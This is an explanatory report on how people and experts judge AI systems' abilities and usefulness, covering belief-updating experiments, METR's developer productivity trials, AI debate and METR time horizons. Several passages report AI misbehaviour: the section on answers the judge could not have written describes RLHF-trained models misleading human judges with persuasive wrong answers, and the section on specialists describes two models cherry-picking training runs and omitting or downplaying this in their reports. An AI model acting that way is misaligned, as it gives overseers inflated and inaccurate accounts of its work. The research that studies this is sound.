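Researchers measured how seeing a language model's answer to one question changes people's expectations about another. They asked members of the public how likely a model was to answer a certain question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's mind, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to. People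 revised their estimates in regular patterns, which a small language model learned to predict fairly well. It predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's belief 46% of the time, compared with 32% for a right answer.

These inferences can make a better model do more harm. The example below adds numbers to one that Vafa and colleagues describe. Model B is at least as good as model A on every question. But a user who sees B solve a multivariable calculus problem assumes that it can also solve simpler single-variable problems, and it can't.

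| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 arithmetic questions | All right | All right |
| 100 single-variable calculus questions | All wrong | All wrong |
| 100 multivariable calculus questions | All wrong | All right |
| What the user trusts it with | Arithmetic | Everything |
| Right answers used | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers used | 0 | 100 |
| Result if a right answer gains $10 and a wrong one costs $30 | $1,000 gain | $1,000 loss |

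If a wrong answer cost less than $10, B would be the better choice despite the user's mistake. Misplaced trust is dangerous when errors are expensive.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using the small model's predictions of what people would expect. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well its answers matched those expectations. For a user who relies on an answer whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. For a user who needs to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

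That reversal is small. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, regardless of how many there are, so making fewer mistakes barely improves GPT-4's score. The result suggests that people find GPT-4's mistakes slightly harder to anticipate, but it doesn't show that relying on GPT-4 would do more harm overall.

### What is hard for people

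One reason for these errors is that people expect what is hard for them to be hard for AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from school mathematics tests. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, and its failure rate was about the same on problems people found easy as on those they found hard.

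The researchers paid 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's answers accurately, and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Difficulty affected predictions about half as strongly for ChatGPT as for a person, so participants didn't treat the two as identical.

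They also interpreted ChatGPT's results as they would a student's. Their expectations rose more after a success on a problem that most people fail than after a success on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than after a failure on a hard one. This makes sense for a student, because a mistake in simple addition suggests weak mathematics in general. For this version of ChatGPT, a mistake on an easy problem was no more revealing than any other mistake.

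Feedback did not fully correct the habit. In a second experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw the result each time. Humans solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of each. The best policy was to give the first set to humans and the second to the AI, but 34% of participants ended up giving every problem to the AI when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers described it as a "black box". The mistake made little difference here, because with ten problems from each set, the best policy would solve about 14.4 of the 20 on average and the AI alone 13.2. The difference could be much larger if the AI were worse at the tasks people find easy.

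Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents some useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is no more helpful than one about baby food, but it is a mistake a person might make. Among parents who saw the stranger kind of mistake, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human kind. The chatbot was usually helpful, so seeing its strange mistakes led some parents to pass up a good product.

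A newer experiment suggests that this effect is not always strong. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 Americans watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with errors the researchers had planted. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that each success would earn them 50 cents. Bids averaged 27 cents after one error and 21 cents after five. But they were only slightly lower when the errors were on simple diagrams (23 cents) than on complex ones (25 cents), and chance could explain that difference. The study was designed to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect.

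In the 2025 study *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. Missing someone who was barely visible lowered the AI's rating by about 30 points, and missing someone obvious lowered it by only about 12 points more. People do react more strongly to mistakes that a human wouldn't make, but in both studies, whether the AI made a mistake at all mattered more.

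### Expecting abilities to rise and fall together

People also expect an AI that is good at one subject to be good at others. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues gave 203 online workers 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI systems that matched the other people's accuracy in each subject.

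Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, and another person to beat them by only 0.8. The rest saw the true scores after every set and soon lowered their estimates of the AI, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. They also still expected the AI's scores in different subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the real patterns were similar. As a result, they underestimated how good it was at its best subjects and how bad it was at its worst.

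The design probably exaggerates this last mistake. Kelly and colleagues selected language models separately for each subject, so that the AI would have human-like strengths and weaknesses. A single model's abilities might be more closely linked, in which case the participants' expectation was reasonable but this AI was unusual. Even so, they didn't fully give up that expectation after 16 rounds of evidence against it.

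### Expecting AI to choose as people do

The studies above are about capability. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) studied something closer to propensity by asking people what an AI would choose when no answer is correct. In January 2025, 300 Americans made nine decisions about gambling, waiting for money, sharing and strategy. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, on behalf of a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was GPT-4o.

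Someone could get this wrong by expecting the AI to choose as people generally do, or by expecting it to choose as they would themselves. He and colleagues separate the two errors with this model of a person's prediction:

prediction = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × (AI's choice − average human choice)

A person who predicts accurately has r = 1 and ρ = 0, so their prediction matches the AI's actual choice. If r is 0, people on average expect the AI to choose exactly as humans do. If ρ is above 0, people who make different choices themselves also make different predictions about the AI. The researchers estimate r from the group's averages, and ρ from how closely each person's prediction follows their own choice.

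| Decision | Average human choice | Average prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's choice | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Chance of cooperating in a game that rewards betrayal | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Guess at two-thirds of the group's average guess (0 to 100) | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

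Across all nine decisions, r was between 0.08 and 0.20, so the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In one case, even this low r overstates how well participants predicted GPT-4o, because the researchers calculate r from distances and ignore direction. Participants expected GPT-4o to bet more than people do, but it bet far less.

The errors went in both directions. Participants underestimated how generous GPT-4o would be when sharing money and greatly overestimated how cooperative it would be in the game. The researchers had it answer without reasoning first, so a newer model that does reason first might choose differently.

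The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the first decision, a participant who gave no tokens would typically predict that the AI would give about 22, and one who gave 50 would predict about 40. Participants' choices also predicted what they expected in a sharing problem they hadn't seen before, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. In a follow-up with 300 new people, participants projected their own choices onto other humans about as strongly as the first group had onto AI. People who used AI more were no more accurate, and He and colleagues found no sign that they projected their own choices much less.

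People who expect an AI to behave like themselves can disagree about the same system, whereas expecting it to behave like the average human shifts everyone's predictions in the same direction. A cautious researcher might therefore expect different things from an AI than a reckless one, though this is a guess because He and colleagues did not recruit AI experts.

### Specialists and newer models

The other experiments didn't test specialists either, and most of the models they used are several generations old. Specialists have seen many more AI failures than the public has, and may have learned not to judge how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. The finding that frequent chatbot users did no better is weak evidence about specialists, because experience with chatbots is a poor substitute for that expertise.

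The closest evidence on specialists comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Before the test began, twelve of the study's own researchers, who work on AI research, evaluation and policy, estimated the chance that an AI agent would write a paper good enough to satisfy the researchers already working on the question. They knew how the agent was set up but not which research questions it would get. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), the agent got a lot of engineering done, but experts rejected both papers it wrote because neither got far with its research question.

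If we count this as one failure, it was 18 times as likely if the chance of success was 10% as if it was 95%. That is strong evidence against the 95% estimate, but it barely helps us choose between 30% and 40%. The spread of answers is more informative than the result, because specialists given the same description of an agent disagreed about what it could do within days. Disagreement about AI's abilities therefore isn't limited to the distant future or to people who know little about AI.

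A model's reputation may explain some disagreements of this kind. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Some participants read an accurate description of their model, and others read that it was a stronger or weaker one. Before using it, those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the people with inflated expectations were, on average, using worse models. Changes in participants' opinions depended on whether the model had met their expectations, and hardly at all on the quality of the work they produced with it.

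Newer models may also be easier to predict in some ways. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that a statistical model could predict 60–90% of the variation in highly capable models' answers from a single underlying belief, and did much worse with weaker models. If a system's choices are consistent, knowing one makes it easier to predict the next. But people might not notice the pattern the statistical model found.

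Asking the AI how well it will do is also unreliable. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. The estimates were most accurate when the researchers told the agents to look for bugs in the work.

### Whether uneven ability explains the disagreement

Researchers often call AI's abilities "jagged", because a system can do very well at one task and badly at another that looks similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system's usefulness therefore depends both on its average performance and on whether people can find the tasks it does reliably.

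Suppose an AI succeeds at 90% of tasks in half of all fields and 10% in the rest. Two experts, one from each half, try it in their own fields and assume it does about as well elsewhere. One concludes that it succeeds 90% of the time and the other 10%, while the true average is 50%. Both have reported their own experience correctly. They would have roughly agreed if they had tested it on the same wide mixture of tasks.

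Current AI is uneven enough that a mathematician and a roboticist could easily form opposite opinions of the same generation of models. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, but in *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a test of physical tasks, the three strongest agents succeeded in only 38% of their attempts at moving objects and 11% of those that involved using tools. Models can also rank differently on different kinds of work. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of office tasks, the model that came 12th out of 16 overall was the best at customer support.

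However, AI's abilities follow some patterns. All 16 models in that test did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones, and all of them found customer support harder than the average task. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) found that six of seven agents did worse on advanced experiments than on basic ones. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did better on the advanced ones, but this may be luck because the whole test had only 35 tasks. It is often reasonable to expect AI to do worse on harder tasks, even though this expectation misled people about ChatGPT in 2023.

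Experts may also disagree about an AI even when they know exactly how often it succeeds, because they care about different uses. If an AI's attack on a computer system works 10% of the time and the attacker can safely try 20 times, the chance of at least one success is 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. A security researcher could reasonably call that AI alarmingly capable. If an AI gets 99% of medical decisions right, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 decisions is 63%, and a doctor could reasonably call it too unreliable to use alone.

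Uneven ability therefore plausibly explains why one expert calls a system brilliant and another calls it stupid. It explains much less of the gap in p(doom), because the sceptics and the concerned participants in the 2023 debate gave almost the same chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. Researchers could test the explanation by asking experts to rate a system, showing them all the same random sample of its successes and failures, and asking them to rate it again. If their ratings moved close together, they had disagreed because of their different experiences with the system.

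## Experiments on judging AI's work and usefulness

In a 2025 METR study, experienced programmers were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Guessing what an AI can do from a few examples is hard, but people who work with it every day might be expected to know whether it helps. Programmers should find this especially easy, because they can run the code and see whether it works.

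### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI made programming faster. In one, programmers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster, but the task was artificial and probably resembled code the AI had learned from. Other experiments measured real work by output such as lines of code, which can rise simply because AI writes longer code.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems. They paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was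 allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

The researchers measured the effect as a change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

They also adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, because the ones in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

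| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% (confidence interval +2% to +39%) |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers believed it had taken about 80. They misjudged the difference AI made even though they weren't bad at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI.

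Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence that this explained the slowdown. Ordinary work doesn't correct such a mistake, because a developer who finishes a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it. Developers therefore don't get the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good intuition needs.

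The slowdown itself applies to a narrow setting. These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with strict standards and many unwritten conventions that the AI didn't know. Programmers who are new to a project, or starting a small one, might have gained a lot from the same tools. The study also had only sixteen developers, and the confidence interval for the slowdown almost reaches zero.

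METR considered the developers' misjudgement a more robust finding than the slowdown. Even if the slowdown was at the bottom of the interval, with AI adding only 2% to completion times, developers who believed they had saved 20% were wrong by 22 percentage points.

### The second experiment

In August 2025, METR began a new experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). By then, many programmers were using agents that could carry out whole tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long the tasks took.

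METR called these data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

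Leaving out tasks of this kind can hide a large benefit. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for a third of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves a sixth of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps every task that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it will find no saving. METR therefore thought its estimates were probably too low, and that developers were likely gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

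TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. So developers may have some idea of which tasks suit AI, even if they misjudge how much it helps. The evidence for this is tentative, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and gave no margins of error.

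The 2025 slowdown is out of date because it was measured with tools that are now several generations old. But the newer experiment gives no reason to think that people have become better at judging how much AI helps them.

### Whether people always overestimate the benefit

People sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how much AI speeds up their work. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a coding experiment in which participants put their own productivity gain at about 35%, less than the real speedup. The developers in METR's study thought they had saved 20% of their time when they had actually lost time. Subtracting a fixed amount from such reports therefore won't correct them.

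Across studies, though, the highest figures tend to come from people's own reports. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that the largest gains, reported by users or vendors, were roughly 70 percentage points above the lowest independently measured effects. Self-deception can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also differed in their programmers, tasks and measures. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some experiments inside companies found significantly more finished code changes with AI, while others found no significant change.

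METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. With AI, a researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but the chart may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates for the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times what it would have been without AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

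Seven respondents to METR's survey claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR could examine published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Few people answered METR's emails, so enthusiasts may be over-represented.

These errors matter to the dispute about danger because Amodei's case for urgency relies partly on AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good and concise as the old, Kwa calculates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher produces, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

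METR's later investigation at Anthropic relied less on impressions and concluded that progress was roughly twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks examining model performance, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. However, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which would be barely noticeable, to 2.9 times, which would support much of Amodei's argument.

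### Answers the judge could not have written

Programmers can test the code an AI gives them, but someone who asks it about an unfamiliar area of law or medicine often has to judge the answer by how it reads. This works fairly well with people, because writing a clear and detailed legal opinion usually requires knowing the law. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so good prose is much weaker evidence that its answer is correct.

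Suppose an AI gives the right answer 70% of the time, and a judge approves 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge approves 81% of all answers, and 78% of the approved answers are correct. If the AI becomes more persuasive without becoming more accurate, the judge might approve 80% of the wrong answers instead of 60%. Approval would then rise to 87%, while the share of approved answers that are correct would fall to 72%.

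In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Judges had a few minutes to assess each answer to a programming problem or a question about a long text. Training made the models better at convincing the judges but not at answering correctly. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programming problems. Those models are obsolete and the judges had little time, so the exact numbers don't carry over to current systems. But training a model to win people's approval still rewards persuasive wrong answers whenever the judges can't spot the mistakes.

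Public rankings based on votes have a similar weakness. On the website LMArena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and choose the one they prefer. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. The two may have differed in ways other than style, but a model's rank clearly depends on more than its knowledge.

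### Specialists who check AI's research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* tested an AI agent on questions that experts had already spent months studying, because those experts may be the best judges of the answers. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, received the central question of each of two unpublished machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per question. The original authors then graded the agent's two papers as if reviewing for a leading conference. They rejected both, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

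The authors were impressed that the agent reviewed the literature well, ran hundreds of experiments and began with ideas similar to their own early ones. But its reasoning was flawed. In one project it tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed. When they failed, it concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called this "a huge leap". A reader who didn't know the subject might have mistaken the conclusion for a careful negative result.

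The agent also had access to AI reviewers, which made many of the same criticisms as the experts. However, they listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats instead of changing its approach. Its own reviewer never accepted a draft, but since both papers were bad, this doesn't show whether that reviewer could recognise a good one.

The experts knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The team that designed the study, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. But a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when the team repeated one of the projects. Anonymous peer review would have avoided some of the bias, but it is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference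 had two committees judge the same papers, and they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them.

The study found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a different experience at Epoch AI. Researchers there asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and after correcting for this and excluding gains from outside the task's rules, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

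Both models' reports made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and used the better ones. If a useless method's scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that had higher scores. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also gave little credit to the earlier work that the methods were based on.

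The two studies set different tasks, which may explain why GPT-5.6 Sol reported a failure honestly in one and inflated its results in the other. Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a given score, while the other study asked for a research paper, which can report that an idea didn't work. Owen and Bye could identify the inflated results because they had both the models' working notes and the finished reports.

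Such checking is slow, and problems are common. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported in December 2026 on an assessment of 135 AI-generated papers. Of these, 84% had integrity defects, and none met all the scientists' criteria.

AI may take over part of the checking. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how many errors AI systems could find in policy research. The best systems found about 30% of them in early 2025, and one found 99% in July 2026. The 99% figure comes from a test with one error per paper, and it doesn't measure how often a system raises false alarms. It is harder to check whether a paper is worth writing. *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (Ai2, 2026) found that small changes to the test's setup could produce very different verdicts.

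### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics avoids much of this problem. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean. A computer then checks that every step follows from the ones before it, so fluent writing can't hide a false step.

OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and provided Lean versions of some of the proofs, according to the Chinese news article *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026). A computer can check the Lean versions, so nobody needs to trust the AI or read every line of those proofs.

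People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. If someone accidentally sets conditions that no number can meet, the computer will accept a proof that all numbers meeting them are prime, because there are no counterexamples. People also have to decide whether a theorem is interesting. But these are much smaller jobs than checking a long proof, so experts should find it easier to agree about what AI has achieved in mathematics than in machine-learning research.

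### Letting AI systems argue before a human judge

For questions without a formal proof, one proposal has two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides between them. The judge may miss a mistake alone but recognise it when the opposing AI points it out. The method relies on false claims being harder to defend than true ones.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested this on people with strong opinions about COVID-19, 34 who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 who doubted it. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

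Participants first gave their own answer and their confidence in it. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite sides over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, one copy argued for one side, which was correct about half the time. Participants then answered again.

| Participants | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after a single adviser |
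|---|---|---|
| Accepted the consensus | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Doubted the consensus | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points, both among people who accepted the consensus and among those who doubted it. It clearly outperformed the single adviser among those who accepted the consensus, but the difference among doubters was small enough to be due to chance.

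Debate helped mainly by helping people keep correct answers. Participants who accepted the consensus abandoned about 13% of their initially correct answers after a debate, compared with 36% after hearing a single adviser. Debate was less good at correcting confident mistakes. Among people who were wrong and at least 70% sure, only a third changed to the right answer after a debate, compared with 42% after hearing a single adviser, although that difference could also be chance.

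The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is right. The published results imply that participants were correct about 84% of the time after hearing an adviser who argued for the truth, and 37% after hearing one who argued against it. If p is the chance that the adviser is right, and people respond in the same way whatever p is, their accuracy would be

0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

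A single adviser would have matched debate's 70% accuracy by being right about 70% of the time, and would have done better than debate by being right more often. Debate is therefore most useful when people have little reason to trust the AI's first answer, which is also when they most need help.

Participants remained overconfident in both set-ups. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the result, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing from a single adviser. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so participants did slightly better than that after debates and worse after a single adviser.

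The researchers could score these answers because scientists had already established which claims were true. The researchers also gave the AI debaters relevant sources to cite. Such sources may not exist for a new scientific question or a forecast about AI.

In a second study, the researchers replaced the human judges with AI systems. After a debate, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19 were right 78.5% of the time, about eight percentage points more than the human judges. AI judges without such a role were right 69.8% of the time, almost the same as the humans.

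## What tests of AI systems can and cannot show

METR avoids much of the difficulty of judging AI's work by using tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its time horizons are now among the most widely shared evidence of how fast AI is improving.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays experienced programmers and other specialists to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, and the longest take a person about 30 hours. An AI agent attempts each task several times, with broadly the same instructions and tools as the people had.

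METR then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and METR chooses h and β to match the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

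horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

In March, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. The curve then predicts the following:

| Time the task takes a person | Predicted chance that Opus 4.6 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 30% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between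 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### How precise the estimates are

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In doublings, that is

log₂(66 / 5.3) ≈ 3.6

If horizons double every four months, the interval covers more than 14 months of progress. The result therefore can't show whether Opus 4.6 was a leap ahead of earlier models or roughly what the trend predicted.

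The interval is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. To find where success falls to half, testers need plenty of tasks well beyond that point, but only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing one task could have moved the estimate from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. METR lowered the estimate to 12 hours soon afterwards, after correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve.

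METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the same results:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Leave out tasks that METR has made public | 7.2 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

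In the third row, giving Opus 4.6 better results surprisingly lowers its score. The model occasionally fails tasks that take people only minutes, and to allow for those failures, the fitted curve has to slope gently, so it takes longer to fall to 50%. Without the failures, the curve is steeper, so the 80% horizon almost doubles while the 50% horizon shrinks.

Most of the alternative methods give a lower estimate, so 12 hours may well be too high, but their estimates generally fall inside the original interval. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of method. Small differences between two models' horizons therefore mean very little, but growth from minutes to hours over several years is much harder to explain as noise.

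### The November 2026 update

In November METR added harder tasks, including some that a computer can't score. On new tasks with checkable answers, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours, doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, had reported the same rate. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computation, but growth had not slowed by November.

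Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, so it works best where a computer can check success quickly, as in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in these two fields and warned that it might not extend to others.

Success on some of METR's new tasks depended on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports both results and adds that the best models' test designs had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models are getting better at this work, but METR has no growth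 rate for it comparable to the 3.6 months. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

This matters for the dispute over whether AI can greatly speed up its own development, because someone has to choose which question to study and may not learn for months whether the choice was good. If AI improves much more slowly at making such choices, people's judgement will limit how fast the research can go, however quickly AI writes the code.

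Measuring even longer horizons will also be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Timing two people on each of 50 such tasks would cost $800,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time-horizon graph is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. Some of the evidence comes from METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The tasks don't involve working or competing with others, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and little changes unless the agent changes it. METR rated its tasks for these and other kinds of "messiness" in its original paper, and no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

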